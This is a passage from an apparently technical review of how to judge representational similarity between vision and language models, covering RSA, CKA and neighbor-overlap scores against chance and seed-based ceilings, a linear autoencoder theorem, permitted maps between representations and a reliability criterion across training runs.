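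With 500-word captions, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA had an RSA of 0.55, which is 58% of the within-family ceiling and 67% of the cross-family ceiling. The second figure seems fairer because the two models come from different developers and were trained differently. Even the cross-family ceiling may be too high, because it comes from comparing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, which has a similar training method. Two vision models with less in common might have a lower RSA, which would put the vision-language pairs closer to the ceiling.

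The table only partly fits Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the modalities differ in fine detail, because agreement within classes is closer to its ceiling than agreement over all images is. With 15 images per class, well over 99% of all pairs join images from different classes, so RSA over all images hardly depends on how similarities are ordered within a class. Averaging the images of each class raises agreement to 84% of its ceiling. The largest disagreement therefore seems to be about how individual photographs relate to photographs from other classes, such as whether a dog on a beach is closer to a boat than a dog on a sofa is.

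#### Longer captions

A low score between vision and language could mean that the captions leave out what the images show. Longer captions raised agreement only up to 100–250 words, though the longest had about 500. Agreement within classes stopped rising at about 100 words. The vision ceiling does not depend on captions, and the language ceiling stayed high at every caption length.

The Wikipedia pairs behave similarly. As the generated captions became longer, RSA between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82, then both levelled off at around 250 words. Language models reading these captions agreed with each other at an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99. With the original Wikipedia captions, a pair of language models from different families reached only 0.75. The original captions therefore limit agreement even between language models, and most published cross-modal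 scores rely on them.

Koepke and colleagues infer that missing information is not the main obstacle, since richer descriptions would otherwise have closed the gap. The high language ceiling supports this less than it seems to, because two language models can agree perfectly about a caption that omits half of the photograph. Their agreement measures how similarly they represent the caption, not how complete it is. All the captions also came from one captioning model, whose extra words may add little that a vision model would represent. The plateau is good evidence that more text of this kind won't help, but a different kind of description might.

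#### Ceilings for neighbor overlap

The ceiling for neighbor overlap depends heavily on how many images per class the evaluation set contains. With one ImageNet image per class, pairs of vision models shared 48–68% of an image's ten nearest neighbors. With twenty per class, the same kinds of pairs shared 73–82%. When there are twenty, most of an image's neighbors belong to its own class in every model, so the models agree more easily. When there is only one, all ten neighbors must come from other classes, and the models differ more about which ones are closest. Adding images beyond twenty per class barely changed the agreement between vision models.

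### Placing a score between chance and ceiling

With both reference points available, a score s has the position

$$\frac{s-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 at the ceiling. For example, take Herbst and colleagues' overlap of 0.143 between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, with chance at 0.0098 and a ceiling of about 0.5 from two language models. The position is 0.133/0.490, or 27%. With their best pair of vision models as the ceiling, at 0.538, it falls to 25%.

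Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of 0.008 in a pool of 15 million pairs, which is much lower on this scale. The overlap expected by chance is below one in a million, so subtracting it makes no difference. Their same-modality pairs had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, and 0.008 is 1.3–2.3% of that.

This calculation is rough because its two values come from different settings. The ceiling of 0.35 to 0.62 is for k = 1 in pools of up to a million Wikipedia inputs, while the 0.008 is for k = 10 in a larger pool from the web. At k = 1, the vision-language overlap was 0.001, which is only 0.2–0.3% of the ceiling. The pools still differ in this comparison, but that probably matters less than k, because the same-modality scores changed very little with pool size. The score is very low relative to the ceiling either way, but the estimate isn't precise enough to report to the nearest percent.

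A score and its ceiling need to be computed with the same k, n, inputs, layer search and preprocessing. Preprocessing is the easiest to overlook. Capping large activations increased the margin by which BLOOMZ's CKA exceeded chance about tenfold, so dividing a score computed with the cap by a ceiling computed without it would give a meaningless number.

How close a pair of models comes to the ceiling also depends on the score used. On ImageNet, vision-language pairs come much closer under CKA than under RSA, so reporting both scores is more informative than averaging them.

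### Is being above chance enough?

The weakest standard in use requires that two models score higher than they would after shuffling. It has a known error rate, anyone can apply it to released models, and a pair that fails has shown no agreement. Every vision-language pair in the reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues passes, and so does the overlap of 0.008. The single-language models pass easily. When later tokens count more, their average CKA is 0.76, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

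Almost any two models would pass a test that only requires their similarity score to beat chance. With 1,024 inputs, even a debiased CKA of 0.01 would be highly significant. Untrained networks can pass too, because some of their inputs already resemble one another. In Usama and Chang's comparison, the untrained networks would pass with a higher score than the trained ones. Beating chance shows that two models have something in common, which is much less than sharing a representation.

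### As close as two training runs

A stricter standard requires two different models to agree as well as two runs of the same model that differ only in random seed. Few people would say that a new seed gives a model a different view of the world, so if a pair matches this seed ceiling, there is no difference left to attribute to objective or data. The simulated learners of Shi and colleagues meet this standard for neighbor overlap, at 99% of the ceiling, but their trained networks reach only 46%.

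The standard is easy to meet when models trained from different seeds have low similarity to each other. Touchent and de la Clergerie's causal and masked encoders had a CKA of 0.435. This is 86% of the 0.503 between two masked encoders trained from different seeds, but the percentage is high mainly because 0.503 is so low.

Shi and colleagues prove that runs with different seeds can learn different representations while solving their task equally well, even in a model as simple as a linear autoencoder. This model multiplies an input by a matrix E to get a short representation, then multiplies the representation by a matrix W to reconstruct the input. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The objective therefore has the same value for all these versions, although the distances between their representations of the inputs differ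 and the CKA between versions is usually below 1.

The starting weights make the choice instead. With very small training steps, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value throughout training. If λ is one of its eigenvalues, the trained network multiplies the variance along a corresponding direction by

$$\omega=\frac{\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}$$

compared with a network whose two matrices are balanced. An eigenvalue of 1.5 doubles the variance and an eigenvalue of −1.5 halves it. Suppose the inputs vary equally along two directions. One run doubles the first and halves the second, while another run does the reverse. Their CKA is 2/4.25, or 0.47, even though both reconstruct every input perfectly.

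That example is extreme. The theorem guarantees only that CKA stays below 1, even with more training data, and CKA could still be high. Shi and colleagues tested it with a tolerance of 0.01, counting two runs as agreeing only if their CKA was at least 0.99. None of 48 pairs agreed at any finite sample size, and none of 500 agreed with unlimited data.

Penalising large weights (weight decay), using the same matrix in both directions, and starting from very small weights each removed the problem. With any one of these changes to training, runs agreed reliably when given 4,096 or more examples. All the runs eventually kept the same directions of the input, even when they stretched them differently, so they held the same information in different geometries.

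The theorem is only a rough guide to larger networks. Shi and colleagues predicted that seeds would disagree about neighbors in CIFAR-5m networks without weight decay, but all 96 pairs agreed within the tolerance when trained on 250,000 images. Conversely, the grammar models of Schulz and colleagues had fairly strong weight decay but reached a CKA of only 0.25 to 0.54. Seeds can evidently differ for other reasons, so one has to measure the ceiling for the specific models being compared.

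No published comparison of vision and language models includes, for both modalities, pairs of models that differ only in random seed. A vision model paired with a language model scores clearly lower on neighbor overlap and RSA than two models of the same modality do. The CKA scores are close, but CKA is the least sensitive of the three measures to the differences between vision and language models.

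### Equal up to a permitted map

Another approach is to state in advance which differences don't count, then test whether anything else differs. For language models, Roeder and colleagues give a reason to allow any invertible linear map: ideal next-token prediction determines the representation only up to such a map. Stitching allows any difference that a small trained layer can correct, and tests whether the second network still works. Embedding translation goes further by learning to convert one model's vectors into another's. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Jha and colleagues that did this for text embeddings without paired texts.

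This standard is useful because it separates information from geometry. The autoencoders pass it, as they should, because each run's representation can be recovered exactly from the other's. But a flexible enough map can fit almost any pair of representations, and even a linear map can when there are few inputs, so the map has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

Zhou and colleagues did this for their single-language models. For each pair of languages, they fitted several maps on about 4,000 sentences and their translations, then tested them on about 1,000 others. They checked how often a sentence's mapped vector was closest to the vector of its correct translation.

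| Permitted map | Correct translation closest | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation or reflection | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Any linear map, plus a shift | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

A rotation found the right translation most often, although the more flexible maps had smaller errors. The ranking of the maps depends on what one measures after fitting them, so the standard has to specify that measure too. Finding the right translations also doesn't imply that distances between points are the same in both representations. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so CKA would be 1 if a rotation matched the representations exactly, but it was 0.71 for these pairs.

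They then tested whether a second model could use the rotated vectors. They took the English model's vector for one country, rotated it, and put it in place of another country in a German prompt about capitals. They counted a success whenever the first country's capital became more likely, even if the model didn't name it. This happened in 85% of cases for German, compared with 98% when the vector came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. The German result is therefore 35/48, or 73%, of the way from chance (50%) to the ceiling (98%). For the other four languages, the success rate was at least 66%. They chose the layers where the rotation and the ceiling did best, so these rates are probably a little high.

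By this standard, language models trained in different languages share a good deal. The evidence for vision and language models is mixed. Schnaus and colleagues found a rotation between the two without paired examples, but it was usually too rough to pick out the right caption. Koepke and colleagues note that Merullo and colleagues used paired examples to learn a linear map connecting a fixed vision model to a fixed language model. The claim that vision and language models share a representation may therefore hold for one kind of map and fail for a stricter one.

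Even a successful map between two models doesn't show that they have the same concepts. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* using sparse autoencoders, which describe each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper distinguishes translation, where one model's features can reconstruct the other's vector, from concept consistency, where the features themselves match one to one.

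Translation between representations and matching concepts are equivalent if every autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly and never decodes two different sets of features into the same vector. Real dictionaries have more features than the vector has neurons, which breaks the second condition. In experiments, training for translation did not reliably produce matching concepts, and training for matching concepts did not reliably produce translation. Usama and Chang argue that similar representations may also serve different computations, which no score here measures.

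### Agreement in most pairs of runs

Shi and colleagues propose a standard that makes all of these choices explicit. One first decides what to compare, such as neighbors, the order of distances or the distances themselves. One also fixes the layers, the preprocessing, n and k, and a tolerance ε for the disagreement. If one trains both models again from scratch, the agreement is reliable when

$$P(\text{disagreement}\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta$$

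where δ is the share of failures one is willing to accept. In their experiments δ was 0.1, so at least 90% of independent pairs of runs had to agree.

The main advantage of this standard is that it supports a claim about two ways of training rather than two particular sets of weights. It distinguishes pairs that all score about 0.8 from pairs that score 1.0 or 0.6 with equal probability, although both average 0.8. It also allows two models to share one kind of structure but not another. For example, the simulated contrastive learners reliably agree on the order of distances once they have enough data, but never on the distances themselves.

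The tolerance is the weak point because no theory determines it and small changes can decide the outcome. In one of the network comparisons by Shi and colleagues, 21 of 96 pairs agreed under one tolerance and 95 of 96 under a tolerance 7.8% larger. They declined to draw a firm conclusion in that case. A sensible way to make the tolerance less arbitrary is to set it from seed pairs before looking at the mixed pairs, for instance by allowing slightly more disagreement than two seeds usually show.

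The other obstacle is the number of training runs required. Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its rate is above 90%. This takes at least 29 pairs, all of which must agree, and at least 58 training runs, because no run may appear in two pairs. With only four pairs, as in the Pythia comparison, the lower end would be 47% even if all four agreed.

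The trained CIFAR-5m networks clearly fail this standard for different objectives, because all 64 mixed pairs disagreed even about neighbors. The standard cannot yet be applied to vision and language models, since the published comparisons use a single run of each. The 204 pairs behind much of the debate come from 29 models, each trained once, so testing more pairs of these models would not show how much a new run would change the score. The published scores still show how demanding a given tolerance would be. If two models had to share half of each image's ten nearest neighbors, the original vision-language pairs would fail, since they reached only 0.16. If the same requirement applied to the single nearest neighbor, two sizes of DINOv2 would also fail, with an overlap of only 0.35 to 0.45.
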